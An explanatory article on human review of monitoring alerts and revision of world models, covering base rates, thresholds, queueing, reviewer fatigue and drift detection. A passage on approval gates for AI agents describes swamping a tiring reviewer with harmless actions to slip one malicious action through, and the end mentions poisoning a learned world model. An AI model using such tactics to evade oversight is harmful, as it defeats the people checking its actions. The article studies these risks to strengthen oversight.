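# Human review of AI monitoring alerts and the revision of the system's world model

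## How an alert compares the world with a model of it

Hospitals, power companies, health agencies and computer security teams rely on systems that predict what their instruments should read if everything is normal, compare that with the actual readings, and alert someone when the gap grows too large. The person who gets the alert has to decide what to do about it. Sometimes that person or a colleague also has to decide whether the system's picture of "normal" has gone wrong. AI developers now face the same two decisions when they run automated monitors over AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) and have staff review what the monitors flag.

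A system's *world model* is whatever it uses to predict what it should observe. AI researchers often use the term more narrowly. *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) describes an internal representation that a system uses to interpret its surroundings and anticipate how they may change. The usual examples are robots and self-driving cars. The broad sense also includes simpler things, such as the equations for a chemical plant or a table of average disease counts for each week of the year.

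### One alert from start to finish

Take an electricity substation, which receives power from the high-voltage network and feeds it to the surrounding district. For six o'clock on a January evening the forecast load is 10 megawatts. The meter reads 13, which is 30% more. (These figures are invented, but the method is standard.)

The predicted figure has to come from a source other than the substation's meter. *Acquiring Better Load Estimates by Combining Anomaly and Change Point Detection* (Bouman, Schmeitz and colleagues, 2024) describes how Alliander, a Dutch grid operator, estimates the load a substation should be carrying. For every 15 minutes of the year, Alliander adds up readings from large customers, average profiles from household smart meters, and machine-learned profiles for the households whose meters it cannot read.

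The *residual* is the observation minus the prediction, here 3 megawatts. *A review of process fault detection and diagnosis* (Venkatasubramanian, Rengaswamy and colleagues, 2003), a survey of methods for chemical plants, divides the work into two steps, generating residuals and then choosing a rule for interpreting them. Residuals should stay close to zero while the plant runs normally and become large when the underlying system has changed.

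Is 3 megawatts large? That depends on how much the load usually bounces around. A neat way of building this in comes from the system that has watched for outbreaks of infectious disease in England and Wales since the early 1990s. Enki, Garthwaite and colleagues (2016), in *Comparison of Statistical Algorithms for the Detection of Infectious Disease Outbreaks*, give its score for each disease each week as

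X = (y − μ) / (U − μ)

where y is the number of cases this week, μ is the number the model predicts, and U is the *threshold*, the value above which the system raises an alert. The designers usually set U so that, with no outbreak under way, a count would exceed it by chance in only about one week in 200. A disease with a score of 1 or more goes on a list for investigation, highest score first.

The same formula applies to the substation. If its load is fairly steady and U is 12 megawatts, the score is (13 − 10) / (12 − 10) = 1.5, and the system sends an *alert*, a message telling a person that an observation or a score has crossed its threshold. If the load is erratic and U is 14, the score is 0.75 and the system sends no alert, although the meter reading is the same. Some monitors skip the subtraction. For instance, an AI tool that reads head scans may give each scan a probability of bleeding,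 and the threshold applies to that probability.

The alert reaches a *reviewer*, the person who examines it and decides what to do. At the substation this might be an engineer in a control room, who can look at the neighbouring substations, telephone a field crew, shift load elsewhere, or wait for the next reading. The engineer can also *escalate* the alert by passing it to someone with more authority or expertise.

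No threshold avoids every error. A *false alarm* is an alert with no real event behind it, and a *miss* is a real event with no alert. Venkatasubramanian and colleagues describe quick detection and tolerable behaviour in normal operation as conflicting goals, because a system sensitive enough to catch a sudden failure early will also react to noise. The share of alerts that correspond to real events (their *precision*) depends on both the threshold and how rare real events are.

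### Four explanations for the same number

An *interpretation* is a candidate explanation of an alert. The four broad interpretations call for different decisions about how to handle the case and whether to make a *model revision*, which is a change to the world model such as new parameters, retraining or a new structure.

| Interpretation | At the substation | Handling the case | Revising the model |
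|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | Many households happened to draw power at once | Wait for the next reading | No |
| Faulty measurement | The meter or its data link has failed | Repair it and disregard the reading | No, but keep the bad readings out of the model's data |
| Real event | A cable failed nearby and engineers moved its customers onto this substation | Check that the equipment can carry the load, and relieve it if not | Usually no, for a temporary event |
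| Wrong model | The operator's records leave out a new estate full of heat pumps | Check the equipment here too | Yes: correct the records and re-estimate |

The last two rows have nearly the same entry under handling the case. Even if the model is wrong, 13 megawatts are still flowing through equipment that somebody expected to carry 10. Finding the error in the model explains the alert but doesn't make the load any safer, so handling the case and revising the model are separate decisions.

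Every row of the table except chance has a counterpart at Alliander. Bouman and colleagues treat five consecutive identical readings as a sign of a communication failure and drop them. They also describe "switch events", in which engineers reroute power around a broken cable and the load on one substation jumps while its neighbour's falls. Badly wrong estimates usually result from the operator's map of the grid assigning customers to the wrong substation, and only rarely from the algorithm.

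The line between a real event and a wrong model is less clear than the table suggests. Venkatasubramanian and colleagues give the example of a heat exchanger that slowly clogs with deposits. The equipment has really changed, and the model's figure for heat transfer is now out of date as well. A stuck valve requires a bigger change to the model, because some equations have to be removed and others rearranged. Duration also blurs the line, since an event that lasts long enough becomes part of how the system normally works. Switch events on the Dutch grid last from a few minutes to several months, and those longer than 42 days include seemingly permanent changes such as grid expansion.

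Which deviations matter also depends on the purpose. Bouman and colleagues want to know each substation's load in normal conditions to help planners decide where to build, so they exclude even a reroute that lasted for months. An engineer on shift when it began would have had to take it into account immediately.

Software often resolves a mismatch between a reading and the model before any person sees it. Grid operators use state estimation, which calculates the most plausible condition of the whole network from many imperfect readings. *Linear State Estimation and Bad Data Detection for Power Systems* (2020) describes a common way to clean these readings. The program first calculates each residual, which is the difference between a reading and its estimated value. It then scales the residuals by their expected spread and finds the largest. If the largest exceeds a threshold, the program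 deletes that reading, recalculates, and repeats until no residual is too large. The procedure always treats a large residual as an error in the reading rather than in the model.

A large residual may not mean that a measurement is wrong. *Diagnosis of Anomaly in the Dynamic State Estimator of a Power System* (2018) reports two simulations of the same artificial system. One put false values into two of the measurements. The other kept every measurement accurate but changed the layout of the network without updating the model. Residuals crossed the threshold in both. In the second case, a program that deletes whichever measurement has the largest residual would discard accurate readings and leave the incorrect model in place.

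A wrong parameter, such as the electrical resistance recorded for a line, disturbs every reading whose calculation uses it, whereas a measurement error does not spread in this way. *High Impedance Fault Detection Through Quasi-Static State Estimation* (2022) uses this difference as a test, and treats a line's parameters as suspect if the power flows at both ends of the line and the readings at the two points it connects are all over the threshold. The test is meant to find physical faults, because a damaged line also behaves as though its recorded parameters were wrong. The pattern can therefore suggest that the problem lies with the line or its recorded parameters rather than the meters. It does not show whether the line is damaged or the database was wrong all along, and someone may have to inspect the line to find out.

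### What happens when the two decisions run together

Suppose a system updates its model automatically from whatever it has recently observed. A real event then enters the data as though it were normal. In disease surveillance the arithmetic is easy to follow. Say the model predicts 10 cases a week, the threshold is 18, and 24 cases arrive: the score is 14/8, or 1.75, and the disease goes on the list. Now say that earlier outbreaks stayed in the data and pushed the prediction up to 14 and the threshold up to 26. The same 24 cases score 10/12, or 0.83, and no one investigates. (Again, invented figures.)

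Designers take precautions to keep anomalies from distorting the model of what is normal. The English and Welsh algorithms fit their predictions to the previous five years of counts and, as Enki and colleagues explain, give less weight to unusually high ones. *Evaluation of the application of sequence data to the identification of outbreaks* (2023), a study of a virus in pigs, tested detection methods with and without a "guard band", a four-week gap between the baseline data and the weeks under examination that keeps the early cases of an outbreak out of the baseline. *Syndromic Surveillance Using Veterinary Laboratory Data* (2013) used a ten-day gap and also filtered out possible outbreak signals automatically. When Alliander's engineers adjust their estimate to fit a substation's meter, they leave out the highest and lowest tenth of the readings so that anomalies can't distort the fit.

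Each of these precautions treats high values as events rather than as part of a new normal, which is sometimes wrong. The original English algorithm raised too many false alarms. Earlier researchers whose work Enki and colleagues build on attributed this mainly to the algorithm discounting high past counts too heavily and using too few weeks of history. The model's baseline was too low, so the algorithm flagged ordinary weeks as unusual.

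The opposite error is a model that fails to change when it should. The usual cause is *drift*, a lasting change in the world or the data that makes a model's predictions worse. Our substation, with its new estate of heat pumps, would raise an alert every cold evening all winter. The engineers would check the first few carefully. By February they would probably be closing them unread, and an alert for a real cable failure would look like all the others. This decline in response after many alerts that needed no action is called *alert fatigue*. Each dismissal is correct on its own, because no event lay behind the alert. The mistake is to record "false alarm" thirty times without asking what those alerts had in common.

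People can also trust a system too much. *Automation bias* is following a system's output, or its silence, instead of checking other available evidence. The North American blackout of August 2003 included a clear case of an operator relying on silence. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* (2004), the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, had stopped working without the control room knowing. When a neighbouring company told an operator there that a major line had briefly disconnected, he dismissed the report as inaccurate or irrelevant and did not investigate why it did not match his own screens. Meanwhile, the regional coordinator's network model was missing a line outage elsewhere. Staff had to correct the model by hand before its software could produce a usable analysis, at 15:41, and by then two of FirstEnergy's main lines had failed.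 The task force classifies the operator's conduct under the broader heading of inadequate situational awareness, and a single case does not show how common automation bias is.

The absence of alerts is also weak evidence about the model, because small residuals show only that predictions have matched observations under the conditions seen so far. Zou gives the example of a self-driving car. Its model may have learned that poor visibility goes with more collisions but still be no use for working out how safety changes when visibility itself deteriorates or a sensor loses accuracy.

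### Who sees what, and who can change what

The engineer on shift usually cannot retrain the forecasting model; that takes an analyst, who is usually outside the control room. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a framework for describing this division of labour. The framework, which grew out of a 2025 research seminar in Germany, separates at least three layers of human oversight. The layers are roles, so one person can fill several. The paper's fullest example is a hospital where an AI tool marks suspected bleeding on head scans.

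*Real-time oversight* concerns single outputs. The radiologist sees the tool's mark and confidence score, along with the scan, the patient's history and any earlier scans. She can ignore the mark, overrule it, ask for a second opinion or call the stroke team. In the terms used above, she handles the case but cannot change the model.

*Systemic oversight* covers many cases at once. Every week or month, or after an incident, senior radiologists, safety staff and the system's designers review alert rates over time, clusters of cases in which radiologists disagreed with the tool, reports of near misses, and changes such as a software update. Part of their job is to tell random variation from drift, which no one can do from a single scan. They can recalibrate or retrain the model, redesign its alerts, restrict it to certain patients or suspend it.

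*Compliance oversight* belongs to regulators, accreditation bodies and compliance officers. They see audit findings, notices of patient harm and whatever the other two layers report, and compare these with the tool's approved use. By requiring retraining or withdrawing approval, they can force a revision that the people in charge of the model have not made.

In automated insulin delivery, the first two layers use the same stream of data. A sensor under the skin of a person with diabetes measures glucose, and a program predicts where the level is heading and adjusts the dose. When the device warns of low glucose, the user can settle that alert with a finger-prick test, since sensors sometimes give false lows, for example when the user is lying on one. At a routine review, typically every three months, a clinician may notice that glucose has repeatedly run high after meals, a pattern no single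 alert would have shown, and conclude that the program's settings do not fit this person's response to insulin.

Systemic reviewers need to know how each alert ended and why the reviewer closed it. In the radiology example, the radiologist may accept, reject or ignore the tool's marks, and must document a disagreement only if it is clinically significant and local rules require a record. A mark that she rightly ignores could therefore go unrecorded unless the software logs it. The air traffic control example is stricter, because the system records every action that controllers take. Even a complete log can omit relevant facts. An insulin pump's log, for example, may show the dose and the glucose level but not that the user had the flu.

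The people who revise a system also have to keep its users informed. In air traffic control, a revised system often has to run in simulation for several weeks without an incident before anyone uses it. Until then, controllers use the old one and need to know which of its alerts have become unreliable. They also need to know when the fix arrives, or they will go on discounting alerts that are now reliable.

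Gaube and colleagues tested the framework on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and radiology, with small teams of co-authors filling in a template for each. They found real problems on paper, such as a hiring case in which two people had formal oversight duties and each might have left the job to the other. The exercise shows that the framework can describe quite different workplaces, but they did not compare harm with and without it. They also doubt that real-time oversight will always be feasible where many AI systems interact, and suggest that such systems may need limits built in before deployment.

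### Kinds of evidence

Probability theory can show how many false alarms a given threshold must produce and how far an alert should shift a reasonable person's opinion of the model. This holds wherever the theory's assumptions do, but it doesn't show whether tired people actually revise their opinions that way. Experiments can test behaviour directly by changing one thing, such as the share of alerts that are false, and measuring whether responses change with it, though the participants are usually volunteers who know that no patient is at risk.

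Field studies in hospitals and security centres observe real staff under real workloads, but often no one knows which alerts were real or which events were missed. Enki and colleagues had this problem with twenty years of disease counts, where a small rise might have been an outbreak or chance. They split each disease's history into a baseline and a set of outbreaks, moved the outbreaks forward by exactly a year, and added the two back together. The result looked like real data, including its seasonal pattern, and the researchers knew where the outbreaks were.

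Accident investigations can reconstruct what people saw and believed minute by minute, which hardly any other source does. But they start from disasters, so they don't show how often the same shortcut did no harm. A company investigating its own AI system has the best access to the records, but it also has a stake in the findings. Laws and company policies are good evidence of who is allowed to change a threshold or retrain a model, but they don't reliably show whether anyone does.

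## How many alerts people can check

Suppose a company's monitor scores 100,000 events a day, such as logins and file transfers, and 10 of them are intrusions. The *base rate*, the share of events that are intrusions, is 1 in 10,000. The monitor raises an alert for 95% of the intrusions (its *sensitivity*) and for 1% of the harmless events (its *false-alarm rate*). Even with these rates, more than 99% of its alerts will be false.

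### Why most alerts about rare events are false

The 10 intrusions produce 10 × 0.95 = 9.5 alerts on an average day. The 99,990 harmless events produce 99,990 × 0.01, or about 1,000. That makes roughly 1,009 alerts, and the precision is 9.5 / 1,009, or 0.94%. In general, with base rate p, sensitivity s and false-alarm rate f,

precision = p × s / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

At six minutes per alert, the reviewers need 101 hours a day. That would take thirteen people working eight-hour shifts and doing nothing else.

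Better sensitivity hardly helps. A monitor that caught all 10 intrusions would still have a precision of only 0.99%, because benign cases outnumber intrusions 10,000 to one. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% helps far more. It reduces the total to 109 alerts, of which 8.7% are real, and the review time to 11 hours.

That second calculation assumes a better detector that raises fewer false alarms and still catches 95% of intrusions. Raising the threshold on the old detector would make it miss more intrusions. If the scores of harmless events and intrusions follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold strict enough for a 0.1% false-alarm rate catches only 81% of intrusions.

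| Monitor | Alerts a day | Intrusions caught | Precision | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,009 | 9.5 of 10 | 0.9% | 101 hours |
| Better detector | 109 | 9.5 of 10 | 8.7% | 11 hours |
| Original with a higher threshold | 108 | 8.1 of 10 | 7.5% | 11 hours |

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applied this arithmetic to computer security. Its example is a small site that logs a million records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. Even a detector that caught everything would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alerts to be real. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alerts would be real. More than twenty years later, *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) reported that most machine-learning detectors still had false-alarm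 rates of around 1%, and very few reached 0.1%. Real alert streams can be worse than the example here. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites a security centre where only 0.01% of alerts were true attacks.

By the same formula, any one event that raises no alert is almost certainly harmless. Of the roughly 99,000 such events a day, an average of 0.5 are intrusions, so the monitor still misses one every two days.

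### Where to put the threshold

Every threshold allows some errors because real problems and harmless events can produce the same score. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates this with pressure inside the eye. In its example, pressure ranges from 0 to 40 units in healthy eyes and from 10 to 50 in eyes with glaucoma, so a reading of 30 could come from either.

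The best threshold is the one where a small move in either direction gains nothing. An appendix by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, gives this condition as a balance. In simpler notation:

p × R(t) × M = (1 − p) × H(t) × F

Here R(t) and H(t) are the heights of the two curves at the threshold t, for real and harmless events. M is how much worse a miss is than a catch, and F is how much worse a false alarm is than correctly staying silent. The left side is what a slightly lower threshold would save in misses, and the right side is what it would cost in false alarms. Botzer, Meyer and colleagues, in *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions*, use the rearranged form:

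R(t) / H(t) = ((1 − p) / p) × (F / M)

The monitor should raise an alert only if a real event is at least this many times as likely as a harmless one to produce the score. The threshold is higher when real events are rarer and lower when missing one would do more harm.

Suppose a miss in the intrusion example costs $10,000 and a false alarm costs $4 in interrupted work, both invented figures. The required ratio is then 9,999 × 4 / 10,000, or about 4. On the bell-curve detector, this ratio gives almost exactly the original settings of 95% sensitivity and a 1% false-alarm rate. A monitor can therefore have the right threshold even when 99% of its alerts are false.

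This calculation left out the cost of the reviewers' time. Six minutes at $60 an hour adds $6 to every alert, real or false. A false alarm now costs $10, the advantage of catching an intrusion drops to $9,994, and the required ratio rises to about 10. The best threshold now gives 92% sensitivity and a false-alarm rate of about 0.5%. Alerts fall from 1,009 to roughly 520 a day, which saves 48 hours of review each day, but the system misses one more intrusion about every three days.

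Alerts can be worth checking even when their precision is only 0.94%. Botzer and colleagues also give a rule for this decision: respond if precision × M is greater than (1 − precision) × F. At the original threshold, the expected benefit is $94 per alert and the expected cost is about $10, so the average alert is well worth checking. The alerts to drop are the ones that barely cross the threshold, because their chance of being real is much lower than the average.

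A system's overall accuracy is a poor guide to how much human review it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 points. To reach 76% reliability, the first needed a human review rate of 39.2% and the second needed 29.6%. The first system's mistakes were probably harder to tell apart from its correct work, so people had to check more of both.

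### How long alerts wait

A daily total of review hours doesn't show how long each alert waits. Suppose a single reviewer clears 10 alerts an hour on average, and alerts arrive at random. Under the standard assumptions of queueing theory (each arrival is independent of the others, and review times vary randomly around their average), the average time from an alert's arrival to the end of its review is

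1 / (alerts cleared per hour − alerts arriving per hour)

If a reviewer can clear 10 alerts an hour, the average delay is half an hour when 8 arrive each hour and two hours when 9.5 arrive. A 19% increase in workload therefore quadruples the delay. At 9.9 alerts an hour, the delay is ten hours. At 10 or more, the backlog grows without limit, even when arrivals exactly equal the reviewer's capacity.

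This happens because a reviewer can't save up idle time. If six alerts arrive together after a quiet twenty minutes, a reviewer who is normally busy 95% of the time has very little spare time to catch up. On average, 4 alerts are waiting or under review in the half-hour case and 19 in the two-hour case. These are long-run averages, so a shift that starts with an empty queue will do better for a while.

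An organisation with 101 hours of review a day therefore needs more than 101 hours of staff time. If the day's 1,009 alerts arrive evenly around the clock, that is 42 an hour, and five reviewers on duty at all times would be busy 84% of the time. At the 0.1% false-alarm rate, one reviewer on duty would be enough, and an alert would take 11 minutes on average, including the wait. Reviewing the highest-scoring alerts first, as with the disease surveillance list in England and Wales, shortens the wait for the alerts most likely to be real but lengthens it for the rest.

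Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, model a system in which an AI gives each task a risk score and tasks above a threshold go to a person. They prove that the cheapest policy sends a task to a person only when the expected cost of leaving it to the AI is at least the fee for the review plus the cost of delaying every other task. The threshold therefore rises as the backlog grows, so a task that would be reviewed when the queue is short may be left to the AI when the queue is long.

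When drift makes the AI less reliable, each unreviewed task is riskier, which is a reason to lower the threshold. But the manager can also expect more tasks to need review soon, which is a reason to save capacity. Wang and Rachev show that the threshold should fall if the added risk outweighs the added congestion, which they think is typical where errors are very serious. They also prove that no threshold is enough if the tasks that a safety standard requires people to check arrive faster than the staff can clear them. The organisation then has to hire more people, take on less work or break its standard.

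They then simulated a content moderation service. The rate of severe errors was 40.9% with a fixed threshold, 4.7% with one that moved with the queue, and 2.5% with one that also moved with the AI's reliability. The comparison with the fixed threshold looks weak, because that threshold was evidently set too high to make much use of the five reviewers, who had an average of only 0.22 tasks between them. The model also assumes that the manager knows immediately when the AI has become less reliable, and that reviewers never make mistakes or slow down.

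### Adding an AI filter

If reviewers can't keep up, the organisation can put an AI filter between the monitor and them. Suppose the filter passes on 95% of the real alerts and 5% of the false ones. Each day, the reviewers then receive 9.0 of the 9.5 real alerts and 50 of the 1,000 false ones. They can check these 59 alerts, about 15% of them real, in six hours. The combined sensitivity of the monitor and filter is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%.

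The filter may be this useful, but the multiplication is valid only if the filter performs as well on the monitor's alerts as it did in testing. Suppose the 95% and 5% come from a test on ordinary events. Applied to the whole stream, the filter would wrongly pass 5% of the harmless events, around 5,000 a day. The monitor's 1,000 false alarms could all be among those 5,000, for instance if both systems react to the same unusual but harmless backup job. The filter would then remove none of the false alarms, and precision would stay below 1%.

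Shared errors also change the combined sensitivity, but in the other direction. If the filter would reject only intrusions that the monitor has already missed, it loses no more of them and the combined sensitivity stays at 95%. The overlap does harm when an organisation adds a second monitor to catch what the first one misses. Two independent monitors, each with 95% sensitivity, would together miss 1 intrusion in 400, whereas two that miss the same intrusions would miss 1 in 20, the same as either one alone.

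Reviewers can make a related mistake when two systems flag the same event, by treating the second flag as independent evidence. Swets and colleagues warn that including the same information twice doubles its weight and distorts the estimated probability. If the filter mostly rereads the evidence that triggered the monitor, its agreement adds little new information.

The filter's misses are also hard to find. It discards about 950 alerts a day, and on average only one in 2,000 of these is a real intrusion. A reviewer who checked discarded alerts at random, at six minutes each, would take about 200 hours to find each intrusion. With less work, an organisation could plant artificial intrusions and count how many the filter lets through, but this tests the filter only on the kinds of intrusion that someone thought to plant.

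### A reviewer who gets tired

All of these calculations assume that reviewers give the thousandth alert of the day the same attention as the first. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) drops that assumption. It considers approval gates, a common safeguard for AI agents that write and run code. Before the agent does something risky, such as deleting files or releasing software, it waits for a person to approve or reject the action.

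Turan collected 125 actions that an agent might propose, deliberately choosing many hard cases. He labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block. A guard made of fixed rules and a language model gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100, and actions at or above a threshold went to the reviewer. With a perfect reviewer and a heavy penalty for letting a dangerous action through, the policy with the lowest total penalty was to send the reviewer almost every action.

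He then replaced the perfect reviewer with a formula for someone who tires:

reliability after n reviews = 1 − 0.02 × (n − C), but never above 1 or below 0.2

C is the number of actions the reviewer can check before tiring. With C at 25, the simulated reviewer is perfect for the first 25 actions and 60% reliable by the 45th. From the 65th onwards, the reviewer catches one dangerous action in five. The formula doesn't account for the reviewer resting.

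| Reviews before tiring (C) | Best share of actions to review | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if the person reviews everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At all three capacities, sending every action to the reviewer let through more of the dangerous actions than sending about two thirds of them. If the share sent is below the best level, the guard allows too many dangerous actions, and if it is above that level, harmless actions take up the attention the reviewer needs for dangerous ones.

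An attacker could exploit this by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In a simulation with C at 25, the attacker had a 40% chance of success after 50 harmless actions against a guard that sent 88% of routine actions for review. Against a guard that sent only 26%, the attacker had no chance until about 100 harmless actions. The more selective guard only delays the problem, though. With around 250 harmless actions, the attack succeeded about 80% of the time against either guard.

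Turan did not test any of this on people. He assumed the decline in reliability, and he says the main result follows from that assumption. The three "reviewers" whose disagreement he measured were a language model playing a cautious, a pragmatic and a compliance-minded person. Their agreement was moderate (0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), with the pragmatic one calling 87 actions safe and the cautious one 45. He credits the idea of a reviewer who tires to earlier work and proposes a human study to measure the real curve. Two thirds of his actions were dangerous by his own labels, so the percentages in the table are a poor guide to a stream in which 1 event in 10,000 is real.

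The result also depends on the order of review. In Turan's formula, only earlier reviews can worsen the decision on an action. If the reviewer took the highest-scoring actions first, adding low-scoring ones at the end could not worsen the earlier decisions and might catch something dangerous. Reviewing everything would then never let more danger through than reviewing only the highest-scoring actions. An approval gate usually can't work this way because the agent is waiting for an answer, but a team that reads logs afterwards can sort them. At least in this model, the case for sending people fewer alerts is therefore stronger for live approvals than for later review.

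### What the arithmetic leaves out

The base rate is usually a guess, and Axelsson acknowledges that his own probabilities were subjective. An organisation can count its alerts exactly, but it mostly learns about real intrusions by detecting them. If tired reviewers dismiss real intrusions as false alarms, intrusions will appear rarer than they are. Putting that lower base rate into the threshold formula will raise the threshold, and reviewers will then find even fewer intrusions.

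Alerts also arrive in clusters. One intrusion at Axelsson's hypothetical site affects ten records and could raise ten alerts, but a reviewer might settle them together in a few minutes, so grouping can greatly reduce the workload. But the substation with the unrecorded heat pumps raises its alerts on cold evenings, and so would every other substation with the same gap in its records. The queueing formula assumes that alerts arrive independently, so it would underestimate the delays on those evenings.

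Reviewers also make mistakes. A person with the same error rates as the AI filter, who recognises 95% of the real alerts and wrongly confirms 5% of the false ones, would report 59 intrusions each day, of which 50 would be harmless events. A reviewer's error rates may also depend on what share of the alerts are false. Axelsson believed that if precision were low, a security officer would quickly learn to ignore every alarm, even with enough time to investigate them all. He offered this as an opinion, and only experiments on people can test it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that people who oversee many fast AI agents may come to trust them too much and gradually lose the skill to check their work, possibly long before anything visibly fails.

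Finally, the formulas treat every false alarm as wasted review time, even one that points to an error in the world model. Six minutes may be enough to close such a case, but comparing it with earlier cases takes longer, and a reviewer with 19 alerts waiting has a strong reason to skip the comparison.

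## When an unexpected observation should change the model

A reviewer who compares an alert with earlier cases has to decide how strongly one odd reading counts against the model. At the substation, the forecast was 10 megawatts and the meter read 13. The cause could be chance, a faulty meter, a fault on the network, or a forecast that leaves out the new heat pumps. The reviewer can weigh these explanations with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on new evidence.

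### Weighing the four interpretations

The rule needs two numbers for each interpretation. The *prior* is its probability before the reading arrived. The *likelihood* is the probability of such a reading if the interpretation is true. Multiply the two, divide by the total for all four, and the result is the probability of each interpretation after the reading. (The numbers are again invented.)

| Interpretation | Prior | Likelihood | Product | After the reading |
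|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.97 | 0.001 | 0.00097 | 8% |
| Faulty meter | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.00300 | 24% |
| Network fault | 0.005 | 0.5 | 0.00250 | 20% |
| Outdated model | 0.015 | 0.4 | 0.00600 | 48% |

On most evenings nothing is wrong, so chance has a prior probability of 97%. But chance would produce a reading this high only one time in a thousand, and each of the other three explanations would produce it fairly often. Given the reading, an outdated model is the most likely explanation at 48%, so an engineer who rewrote the forecast now would be wrong slightly more often than right.

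Suppose the engineer checks the neighbouring substation and finds that its load is also well above forecast. Heat pumps missing from the model would probably affect both substations, so the likelihood of this second reading is 0.9 if the model is outdated. It is only 0.3 for a network fault, because rerouting power around a fault often lowers the neighbour's load. It is 0.1 for chance and 0.05 for a faulty meter. With the last column of the table as the new priors, the probability of an outdated model rises to 84% and that of a network fault falls to 12%. Chance and a faulty meter get about 2% each.

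The second step works only if the neighbour's reading is independent evidence. If both meters send their data through the same link, one failure could push up both readings. Raising the likelihood of the second reading under a measurement fault from 0.05 to 0.8 lowers the probability of an outdated model to 62% and raises that of a measurement fault back to 28%. The result also depends on the priors. If outdated models were ten times rarer than the table assumes, a network fault would be the most probable explanation after both readings, at 49% compared with 35% for an outdated model. An operator can estimate priors from how earlier alerts ended, if reviewers recorded the reasons.

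Even with an 84% probability that the model is outdated, a repair crew may still have to go out before the records are corrected. Suppose a visit costs $2,000 and an unattended cable fault would do $200,000 of damage. The visit is worthwhile whenever the probability of a fault is above 1%, and here it is 12%. Correcting the records can wait until morning. The visit also helps to determine whether the model is outdated, because if the crew can rule out a network fault, the probability that it is outdated rises to 96%.

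Bayes' rule describes consistent reasoning from stated assumptions, and people may choose among explanations quite differently.

### Drift too slow to raise an alert

Houses usually get heat pumps one at a time, so the load may rise gradually without ever jumping by 3 megawatts. Suppose the system raises an alert when a residual exceeds three standard deviations (a measure of how much the residuals normally vary). If the heat pumps add a steady one standard deviation, no single evening crosses the threshold. But the residual is positive every evening, when it should be negative about half the time.

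A *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM, picks up this kind of pattern. After each reading, the system updates a running total:

S = max(0, S + z − k)

Here z is the latest residual in standard deviations and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. S starts at zero, and the system raises an alert when S exceeds a limit h. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, each residual of one standard deviation adds 0.5 to S, which reaches 5 after ten such readings and passes the limit on the eleventh. The "max" keeps S from going below zero, so a run of low readings can't offset a later rise.

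If residuals are independent, follow a bell curve and average one standard deviation too high, the CUSUM takes about 10 readings on average to raise an alert, while the three-deviation threshold takes about 44. When nothing has changed, the CUSUM gives a false alarm about once in 930 readings and the simple threshold about once in 740, so the CUSUM detects the shift faster without giving more false alarms. It is worse at detecting sudden jumps. A single residual of five standard deviations raises S from zero only to 4.5, which is not enough for an alert, so it makes sense to run both tests. Assuming independence is optimistic for a substation, because a cold spell can push a whole week of residuals in the same direction.

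A rising CUSUM makes chance a much less likely explanation, but it doesn't identify what has shifted. A meter that slowly loses its calibration would produce the same curve as the heat pumps, so the engineer still has to weigh the possible causes.

Even when the model is at fault, either its inputs or the relation between those inputs and load may have changed. In an unusually cold January, the temperature inputs change, but the relation between temperature and load may stay the same. Heat pumps change that relation, because the district now draws more power at the same temperature. The engineer can tell these apart by checking the residuals on evenings with temperatures that are common in the model's data. If the residuals are high there too, the relation has probably changed. A model with little data from severe cold needs more data from cold evenings, whereas a model of an outdated relation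 needs less weight on its old data. Warning models for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, can drift in either way.

Software can check for unfamiliar inputs without waiting for outcomes. Jha, Rushby and Shankar (2020), in *Model-Centered Assurance For Autonomous Systems*, describe one method for camera images. A neural network compresses each image and then reconstructs it, and a poor reconstruction suggests that the image is unlike those in the training data. They think such checks are prudent but don't rely on them much, because changing a few pixels can often defeat them. A check on inputs also can't detect the heat pumps, because the temperatures are ordinary. *Mutual Information Surprise* (2025) similarly criticizes existing measures of surprise for only measuring deviations from a fixed model, and argues that they should detect changes in both the inputs and the system.

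### Revising too early or too late

If the engineer adds the heat pumps to the records straight away and the real cause was a cable fault or a bad meter, the alerts stop but the problem remains. Waiting causes more alert fatigue if the model really was outdated.

The engineer can decide how long to wait by comparing the cost of a mistaken revision with the cost of keeping an outdated model. Suppose a mistaken revision costs $50,000 on average and an outdated model costs $500 a day. If the probability that the model is outdated is 84%, revising now has an expected cost of about $7,800, which is the roughly 16% chance of a mistake times $50,000. Waiting has an expected cost of about $420 a day. The engineer should therefore wait if an inspection can settle the matter within 18 days, and otherwise revise now. A revision needs less evidence if it is easy to undo. If the company keeps the old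 version and can restore it quickly, a mistaken revision might cost only $5,000, and waiting would be worthwhile only if the inspection took less than two days.

Systems that update themselves revise their models early by default. If the forecast moves a tenth of the way towards each new reading, a lasting shift of one standard deviation produces residuals of 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on, and the CUSUM peaks at 1.7 and falls back to zero without raising an alert. This is convenient if the cause is heat pumps, but dangerous if it is slowly failing equipment or an intruder who raises false readings a little at a time. Stanford Law School's *World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment* (2026) recommends defending a system's learned picture of its surroundings as a target for attack. An adversary could poison the data used to build it or manipulate the sensors that update it, and the error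 could then spread to every system trained or certified with it.

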